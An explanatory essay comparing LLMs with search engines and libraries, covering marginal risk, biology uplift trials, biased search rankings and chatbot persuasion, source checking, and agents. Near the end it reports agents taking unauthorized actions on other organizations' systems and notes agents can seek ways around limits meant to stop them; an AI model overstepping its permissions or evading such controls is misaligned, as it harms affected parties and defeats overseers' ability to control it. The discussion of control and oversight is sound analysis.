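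Other research is more favourable to LLMs. *The calculator analogy* reviews four large meta-analyses from 2025, which pool the results of many studies. In all four, LLM use is associated with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. These studies don't compare LLMs with search engines, so an LLM could improve on ordinary teaching and still be no better than Google. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen describe a direct comparison by Xu and colleagues, in which people finished information-seeking tasks faster with ChatGPT than with Google and were more satisfied. However, ChatGPT did badly on fact-checking tasks.

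Outside experiments, people rarely have to choose between a language model and a search engine. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) recorded the browsing of 308 Americans, and most sessions in which people used an LLM also included a search engine. LLM users visited an average of 20.8 different sites in sessions where they used both, 17.1 when they only searched and about six when they used only an LLM. People may turn to both tools when a task is difficult, so this doesn't show that adding an LLM makes them explore more. Sessions with an LLM and no search engine were rare, so an experiment that gives people only a chatbot tests something they seldom do in their own browsing.

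### Why risk assessments start from search

The comparison with search also matters when people ask how dangerous a model is. An LLM may be able to explain how to pick a certain lock, but a library book may explain it too. Suppose that 60 out of every 1,000 would-be burglars could learn to open the lock from books and websites, and 66 could learn it with an LLM as well. The model is responsible for only the last six. This is its marginal risk:

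marginal risk = risk with the model − risk with the tools people already have

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, applies this idea to models that anyone can download. As *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) explains, an assessor first identifies a threat, then works out how serious it would be without the models and how well existing defences deal with it. After that, the assessor looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily people could defend against it, and lists the remaining uncertainties. For a model that people use to find information, the natural comparison is with web search.

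When assessors estimate the risk a model adds, they leave out what libraries already offer, because withholding the model wouldn't remove it. But the baseline has to be what people can actually do with a search engine, which is much less than the library's contents would allow. The research on fish oil and the research on Raynaud's disease were both public for years before Swanson connected them. If a model makes scattered facts usable for the first time, it adds risk even though every fact was already public.

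Marginal risk is the risk a new tool adds to that of the tools people already use. Estimating it is a more careful version of the "we have managed before" argument, which assumes that the new tool adds nothing. The estimate depends heavily on the reference point. If developers compare each new model only with the previous one, five increases of 10% may each look small, but together they raise the risk by 61% (1.1⁵ = 1.61). The search engine baseline is also changing, because search engines now display LLM answers, which researchers have to block to get a clean comparison.

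Some risks have no such baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without LLMs and then the risk LLMs add, but notes that this doesn't work in the same way for loss of control. No search engine has ever pursued its own aims and escaped human control, so there is no earlier rate to subtract.

### Novices with and without an LLM

Researchers have tested marginal risk most thoroughly in biology, because of the fear that LLMs could help untrained people do dangerous work. They call the improvement a model gives its users "uplift". Two early studies found little of it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet alone, which could have been due to chance. An exercise by the research organization RAND found no significant difference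 either.

Two trials from February 2026 used newer models and got very different results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Half could use the internet but not LLMs, and the other half could use both the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

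With so few successes, the trial could detect only a very large effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with LLMs and 19% without. There were some signs of a smaller benefit, since the LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

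Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Manual skills are probably easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. Between the second and the eighth week, people with LLMs became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology tasks that they could do entirely on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, sometimes with LLMs and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, each did longer tasks under just one of those conditions. Across eight sets of tasks, people with LLMs had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer, and their accuracy was over 17%,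 compared with about 5% for people with only the internet.

Novices with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The experts worked without LLMs and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this doesn't mean the novices had become experts. On most sets, the best model alone did better than the novices using models. As in the medical trial, people didn't get as much out of the models as they could have.

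LLMs gave no advantage in one set of tasks, where people scored 58% without them and 53% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suspect this is because they gave every participant the most important published paper for the task, which may have left the LLM with less to add. Problems with the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less certain than the others.

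A third, larger trial set a stricter standard. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) compared an Amazon model, before its release, with public tools such as internet search. They tested 527 non-experts in four fields, including 139 in biology. They counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared both when people started from scratch and when they revised earlier work. They found no material uplift in biology. They found it in one of the other fields, but it no longer appeared in a retest after Amazon had changed the model.

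Together, the trials suggest that LLMs help novices more with answering questions on a screen than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reaches the same conclusion. All the models tested are older than the best ones of late 2026, so the numbers are a poor estimate of what current models add.

### When a better tool makes a better user

The trials gave users very different amounts of work to do:

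| Trial | What the user still had to do | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Medical scenarios | Describe the symptoms and choose among suggestions | Search users at naming conditions, neither at choosing a response |
| Advice for a friend | Understand the topic well enough to explain it | Search users |
| Familiar debates | Take in the arguments and form a view | Neither |
| Laboratory work | Carry out the work by hand | Neither clearly, though LLM users got further |
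| Biology on a computer | Pass on a written question and submit an answer | LLM users |

LLM users had the clearest advantage when the problem was already written out in full and they could submit the model's answer with few changes. In such cases, a better model should improve users' results almost as much as its own score. The medical scenarios were also written out in full, but participants described them in their own words instead of copying them into the chat. This is closer to real illness, where patients don't have a complete list of the relevant facts.

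A better model helps less when the user's own abilities limit the result. In the laboratory, a novice with perfect instructions would still have been using unfamiliar equipment without hands-on training. Like a library, the LLM couldn't complete that task without someone to do the lab work.

Users also gain less when they can't recognize a good answer. In the medical trial, a relevant condition was often on the screen, but the user left it out of their answer. Someone who already knows a subject can often tell which of three suggestions makes sense, as the barber could with a list of books about hair. Beginners may get less out of the help even though they need it more.

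One solution is for the model to do more of the user's work, by interviewing the patient or running the whole search as an agent. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This is an improvement on Norman's system view, because the person and the tool together get more answers right, but on his personal view the user may be no more capable than before. That matters little to a patient who only wants to know whether to call an ambulance, but it does matter to a student with an exam in two weeks.

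## Can users check and limit a language model as they can a search engine?

Users who let a model do more of the work have to trust it with more. The "we have managed before" argument is based on the record of libraries and search engines, but those tools came with protections that LLM users may not have.

### What protected the users of older tools

A library or a search engine directs its users to named sources. A reader who doubts one book can compare it with two others on the same subject. Neither a library nor a search engine acts on what it finds, so a catalogue that lists a dangerous medical handbook harms nobody until someone follows the handbook's advice.

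Often, other people have also checked the source or have to answer for it. Farrell and colleagues list institutions that tempered earlier technologies, including editors, peer review and libel laws for print, and election law, deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission for democracies and markets. They add that these institutions worked unevenly, needed continual revision, and exist only because people worked for a long time to build them. Some came very late. The United States introduced national deposit insurance in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed, and the journal *Nature* made peer review a requirement only in 1973. So "managing" the older technologies often meant repairing damage.

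These institutions don't fit LLMs very well yet. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely wrote that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for libel and lost in a Georgia court in 2025, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim. Only the journalist, who happened to check it, had seen ChatGPT's claim. At a newspaper, an editor could have caught the same sentence before publication, and thousands of readers could have complained afterwards.

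| Protection | Library | Search engine | LLM answering from its training | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named sources | Yes | Yes | Not reliably | Often |
| Sources the user can open and compare | Yes | Yes | Only after a separate search | Yes, if the links are right |
| No action without the user | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Institutions that check or punish | Editors, peer review, libel law | The same, plus rules on advertising | Few so far | Few so far |

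### Spam and advertising

The first two columns make the older tools look safer than they were. *The Future of Search* (MacKenzie, 2025) describes how, in the 1990s, the owners of porn sites filled their pages with popular search words, often in the same colour as the background so that visitors couldn't see them. People who searched for "skiing" or "best colleges" got links to porn. Google's link-based ranking reduced the problem a lot but didn't eliminate it. Before each new version of the index, the engineer Matt Cutts organized a "Look for Porn Day" to find what the ranking had missed.

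Spam was a manageable problem because users noticed it immediately. Someone who wants a ski resort and gets porn knows the search has failed, and may switch to another search engine. Google therefore had plenty of evidence and a strong reason to fix the problem.

Bias in favour of advertisers is much harder to notice. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, warned about it as students in an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). When they searched for "cellular phone" on their prototype, one of the top results was a study of how phones distract drivers. They thought a search engine that sold phone advertisements would find it hard to justify that result to its advertisers, and they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers".

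Brin and Page had already seen examples. A search engine called OpenText reportedly sold places at the top of its results, and the uproar helped end it as a business. Another major search engine didn't return a large airline's home page to people who typed the airline's name, and the airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that search. Brin and Page worried most about the subtler method of slightly raising friendly companies' scores and slightly lowering their competitors'. They proposed a transparent search engine run by academics.

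Google instead became the largest search engine funded by advertising. MacKenzie reports that search advertisements brought its parent company nearly $200 billion in 2024. This doesn't show that Google tilts its ordinary results, and advertising rules offer some protection. In 2002, for example, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission told search companies to mark paid results clearly. But labels on advertisements don't reveal small adjustments to unpaid results, and users have no correct ranking to compare those results with.

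OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and promised to keep them separate from the answers. A search user who suspects bias can at least scroll down to other results, but a chatbot user usually gets one answer, which may not mention a competing product.

### Biased rankings and undecided voters

The psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested how much a biased ranking could influence people. They published five experiments in 2015, which Epstein reprinted in *America's Digital Shield* (2023), his testimony to a US Senate committee. The 4,556 participants read short biographies of election candidates, said how they would vote, researched the candidates for up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine called Kadoodle, and then said again how they would vote.

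Kadoodle offered everyone in an experiment the same 30 real search results, but in different orders. In the American experiments, which used the 2010 Australian election, one group saw pages favourable to Julia Gillard first, a second saw pages favourable to Tony Abbott first, and a third saw a balanced order. Very few Americans knew either politician. The largest of these experiments had 2,100 participants, 700 in each group:

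| Order of results | Would vote for Gillard before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillard first | 317 | 489 | +172 |
| Balanced | 333 | 377 | +44 |
| Abbott first | 316 | 228 | −88 |

Gillard gained 44 votes even among people who saw the balanced order, presumably because the pages themselves made her look better. Compared with that group, the order favouring her added 128 votes and the order favouring Abbott took away 132. So a biased order changed the votes of 18% or 19% of the people who saw it.

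Epstein and Robertson reported a higher figure, 37.1%, which they called "vote manipulation power". They divided the votes gained by the favoured candidates in the two biased groups (172 + 88 = 260) by the votes those candidates had at the start (317 + 384 = 701). In the three smaller experiments in San Diego, with 102 people each, the figure ranged from 36.7% to 63.3%.

Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that this measure adds together the effects of helping rival candidates, although anyone rigging a real election would help only one. She is right that 37% is not the share of people who changed their votes, which was about half that. But a voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by two votes. For a close race between two candidates, Epstein and Robertson's formula for the largest margin a biased ranking could overturn therefore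 works fairly well:

margin = share of voters online × share of those who are undecided × vote manipulation power

If 80% of voters are online, 10% of them are undecided, and the manipulation power is 25%, the margin is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2%.

The bigger problem is that real voters may not behave like the participants. For the fifth experiment, Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,150 undecided voters during India's 2014 election. Most of them knew the three main candidates well, and the manipulation power fell to 10.6%. Zweig calculates that each favoured candidate gained between 2% and 4% of the people in the relevant group. The widely quoted figure of 80%, which she also criticizes, comes from a subgroup of moderate Republicans in the American experiment, and anyone who looks at enough subgroups will find an extreme one by chance.

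The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung expected to find noise in the experiments and were surprised that all 60 comparisons they counted went in the predicted direction (*Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?*, The Daily Beast, 2015). But they thought the experiments had little to do with voting, because participants gave an opinion, read what the researchers supplied, and immediately gave another opinion. The rankings were also far more biased than any real search is likely to be. Brookings' *Can Search Results Swing an Election?* adds that many voters don't use a search engine to choose a candidate.

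Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a congressional committee that the company had investigated Epstein's findings and found the method flawed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019). The experiments measured what a biased ranking could do, but did not test whether Google had ever used one.

Later studies have also found the effect, though most are from Epstein's own group. Epstein and Li (2024) used the same design in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* to study opinions on artificial intelligence, fracking, and whether people are born gay. They found shifts of 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8%, respectively, among people without strong opinions.

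In the first San Diego experiment, 75% of the people in the biased groups showed no sign of having noticed the manipulation. When the researchers moved one page favouring the other candidate up to third place, nobody showed any sign of noticing. These figures probably overstate how many people missed the bias, because the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" them. The results still suggest that users can't be relied on to detect a biased ranking.

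Warnings reduce the effect of biased search rankings. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, found a shift of 39.0% without a warning, 22.1% with a simple one and 13.8% with a more detailed one. Only alternating the results for the two candidates removed the effect. A regulator could impose this limit on a search engine, at least for elections, because the positions in a ranked list can alternate between candidates.

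### Persuasion in conversation

A chatbot writes its own arguments instead of rearranging a list, and it can respond to each objection the user raises. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* describes an intermediate case, in which undecided voters got a single answer from a box above the search results or from a simulated voice assistant. One biased spoken answer shifted preferences by more than 40%, and several in a row shifted them by more than 65%. These experiments used the same measure and the same little-known Australian candidates, so the percentages are high for the same reasons.

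Experiments with LLMs have used better-known candidates. In a paper published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that argued for one side in a real election. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about 10 points. The chatbots persuaded people mostly by offering facts and evidence, and were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from doing so.

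The larger of the American shifts was about four times the effect researchers had measured for political advertisements in earlier presidential elections, though both shifts look small. They aren't directly comparable with the Indian search results, because one experiment measured points on a scale and the other counted votes. Still, both experiments suggest that people who already know the candidates are hard to persuade with either tool.

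In a *Science* paper from the same month, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which people often fear most, made less difference. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. More than a third of the effect of conversations with one model remained a month later, whereas Epstein and Robertson couldn't rule out that the effect they measured wore off within hours.

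Every participant in the search experiments could reach the other side's pages by clicking through to page five, even if few did. In a chat with a language model, the other side's case may not appear at all, and a user who wants to check 20 factual claims has to look up each one.

Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge such claims. This is an advantage over a ranked list, which tends to return pages that match the words of the question, including its false premise. But users depend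 on the company to build a chatbot that corrects false premises rather than arguing for them.

### Do people open the sources?

Many LLMs now give links with their answers. These can restore the protection of the librarian's card only if people open the links and the linked pages support the answer.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyses the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 18% produced an AI summary. Most summaries cited at least three sources, but people clicked on a cited source in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

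People may not need to read further when a summary answers an easy question. The searches that produced summaries were also more often long or phrased as questions, so Pew's figures don't prove that summaries caused the whole drop. The figures also show that users of ordinary search opened a result less often than the "we have managed before" argument might suggest. But someone who opens no links after an AI summary may still come away with a complete answer, whereas the snippets in an ordinary search usually provide only a few words.

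Surveys give a higher figure for chatbots. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. People may remember the times they checked better than the times they didn't, and someone who clicks only occasionally can truthfully say yes. Pew's count of actual clicks is a stricter test.

The links often deserve a check. For EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers to 30 news questions by the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers:

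| Significant problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Any significant problem | 45% |

Sourcing problems included claims that the cited page didn't support and answers with no source. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical radio sketch as a news report and added words to a quotation from it. The link it gave for the sketch led to an unrelated video from *The Telegraph*.

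Gemini accounts for much of the 31%, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Perplexity and Copilot. The broadcasters also had a stake in the result, since they want AI companies to credit them and send them readers. The answers date from May and June 2025, before the current models. In the BBC's own evaluations, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in its first study to 37% in this one.

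Suppose that 31% of 1,000 answers are badly sourced and that readers open a link in 1% of answers, whether the sourcing is good or bad. Readers would then open a link in about three of the 310 badly sourced answers. Even if they clicked ten times as often, about 280 would go unchecked. This is only an illustration, because the two percentages come from different products.

Few library readers check a book's references either. They benefit because a reviewer or specialist has checked them, and every reader gets the same text. An LLM writes a new answer for each user, so one user's correction may not help the next. Search engines share part of this problem. Epstein and Li point out that results pages appear for one user and then vanish, leaving no record to examine later, though the pages they link to remain.

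Audits sample many answers, so they can catch some errors that individual users miss, and newer audits suggest that the errors are changing. Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) reports that chatbots can get their facts right and still fail on context and judgement, for example by lending conspiracy theories some legitimacy. A user can catch a false date by opening a link, but can't easily tell that way whether an answer has given a fringe theory too much space. More people are also being exposed to such errors. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites a survey in which 10% of people used chatbots for news.

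### When checking is easier than finding

A user can check some answers without a source. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by trying each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, the last of them by 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, whether the factors came from a professor, an LLM or a guess. For numbers hundreds of digits long, finding the factors can be practically impossible, while the multiplication still takes a computer a fraction of a second.

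Machine-checked proofs have the same advantage. A person who could never have found Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem can run a proof checker on it, and then has to make sure only that the formal statement says what it should. Other tasks are much less convenient:

| What the LLM supplies | What it takes to check |
|---|---|
| The factors of a number | One multiplication |
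| A formal proof | A proof checker, and a person who reads the statement |
| A quotation from a named book | Opening the book at the right page |
| A computer program | Tests, which miss whatever nobody thought to test |
| A diagnosis | Much of the original examination |
| Advice on which career to choose | Years of waiting, and no way to see how the other career would have gone |

A diagnosis is hard to check because any missing facts are about the patient. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, a user who left out how suddenly a headache had begun got the wrong advice. To check that advice, someone would have had to know that the suddenness mattered, which is already much of the diagnosis. Another doctor can check a diagnosis, but only by asking most of the same questions.

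Length makes checking harder too. Suppose an LLM writes a report with 50 factual claims, two of them false, and a reader checks five at random. The chance of missing both errors is

45/50 × 44/49 = 0.81

If two of the 50 claims in a language model's answer are false, a reader would have to check 34 claims at random to have at least a 90% chance of catching one of the false ones. Search engine users rarely face this problem because they collect the claims themselves, one page at a time.

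Users can ask a second LLM to check the first. This works well when the second model can open each source and compare it with the claim, which is a fairly well-defined task. It works less well for judgments, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 LLMs in 2025 and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two advisers who are each wrong 10% of the time will both be wrong only 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but two LLMs that share training text offer less protection than that.

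### Tools that become agents

All this checking depends on the user seeing the answer before anything happens, as did Karnofsky's 2012 case for "tool AI". His example, Google Maps, suits that case well because a driver can understand a route at a glance and turn round if it is wrong. But a plan to reorganize a company's computer network may have hundreds of steps, and the manager who approves it may understand very few of them. The system is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense, but the manager's approval offers much less protection.

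The writer Gwern Branwen gave a fuller reply in his 2016 essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". He argues that a company that lets its system act will beat one that has a person approve each step, because people are slow and expensive. A high-frequency trading firm that waited for a person to approve each trade, for instance, would miss nearly all of them. He also argues that even someone who only wants good answers has a reason to build an agent, because a system that can choose what to look up, which experiment to run and what to practise next learns more and becomes more capable than one that waits for people to supply the data.

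Both arguments have held up well. An LLM that writes its own search queries gives better answers about recent events than one that relies on its training, and agents solved the ARC-AGI-3 games by trying moves and watching what happened. Karnofsky was describing how people could build AI safely, not predicting what they would choose to build, but the "we have managed before" argument is about the systems people actually use.

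Users give up approving each step an agent takes because it takes too long. If an agent takes 200 steps and the user spends ten seconds on each, the approvals take more than half an hour, which may be more time than the task is worth. But if each step has a 99.5% chance of being right, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. Developers usually compromise by having the agent ask for approval only before the most important actions. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025, was designed to ask before it placed an order or sent an email. This works as long as the system correctly identifies the important actions and users read the request before they click "yes".

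As of late 2026, people use LLMs in all these ways. A chatbot that answers a question about hair is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense, while a coding agent may edit files and run programs for hours before anyone looks at the result. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had taken unauthorized actions on other organizations' systems. Catalogues and search engines cannot take such actions.

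### Can the less intelligent stay in control?

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, doubts that people can keep control of systems more intelligent than they are. He told BBC radio in December 2024 that he knew of very few cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. His only example was a baby controlling its mother, which he credited to evolution.

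Libraries are not a counterexample to Hinton's argument, because they have no aims and so don't need to be controlled. His example of a mother and baby is more hopeful than it first appears, because the baby gets its way through its mother's care rather than by outwitting her. In 2025 Hinton himself suggested that developers try to give AI systems something like maternal instincts. Control would then depend on the system's aims, which developers don't yet know how to guarantee.

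The most common reply is that people already manage experts who know far more than they do. LeCun made this point about his own staff, and the same goes for a minister who relies on engineers or a patient who relies on a surgeon. A person can indeed direct an expert's work without matching the expert's knowledge. But the minister can ask a rival engineer for a second opinion, the surgeon can lose a licence, and both experts need sleep, money and the goodwill of other people. They also have roughly the same general ability as the people they work for. In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined what economists' models of employers and agents imply about AI, and found that economists rarely model an employer who is much less capable than the agent. People's success in managing human experts is therefore little evidence that they could manage a system that surpasses them at nearly everything.

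Farrell and Shalizi reply that people already live with markets and bureaucracies that nobody fully understands. This comparison avoids the problem of general ability, since a market processes far more information than any trader. But nobody quite controls a market, either. People limit markets with laws, often after a crisis. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, and automatic trading programs made the fall worse. Regulators then introduced rules that paused trading in a share if its price moved too far within five minutes.

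Rules that halt trading when share prices fall sharply are a good precedent for limiting a system that is faster than its supervisors. They take effect before a person could react, and nobody has to understand why prices are falling. Developers can build similar limits for LLM agents, such as a spending cap or an automatic halt when an agent tries to open a forbidden file. These limits work best when the danger has a simple sign, such as a falling price. They are less useful against bad advice, which has no such sign. Unlike a share price, an agent can also look for a way around a limit it meets while pursuing its goal.
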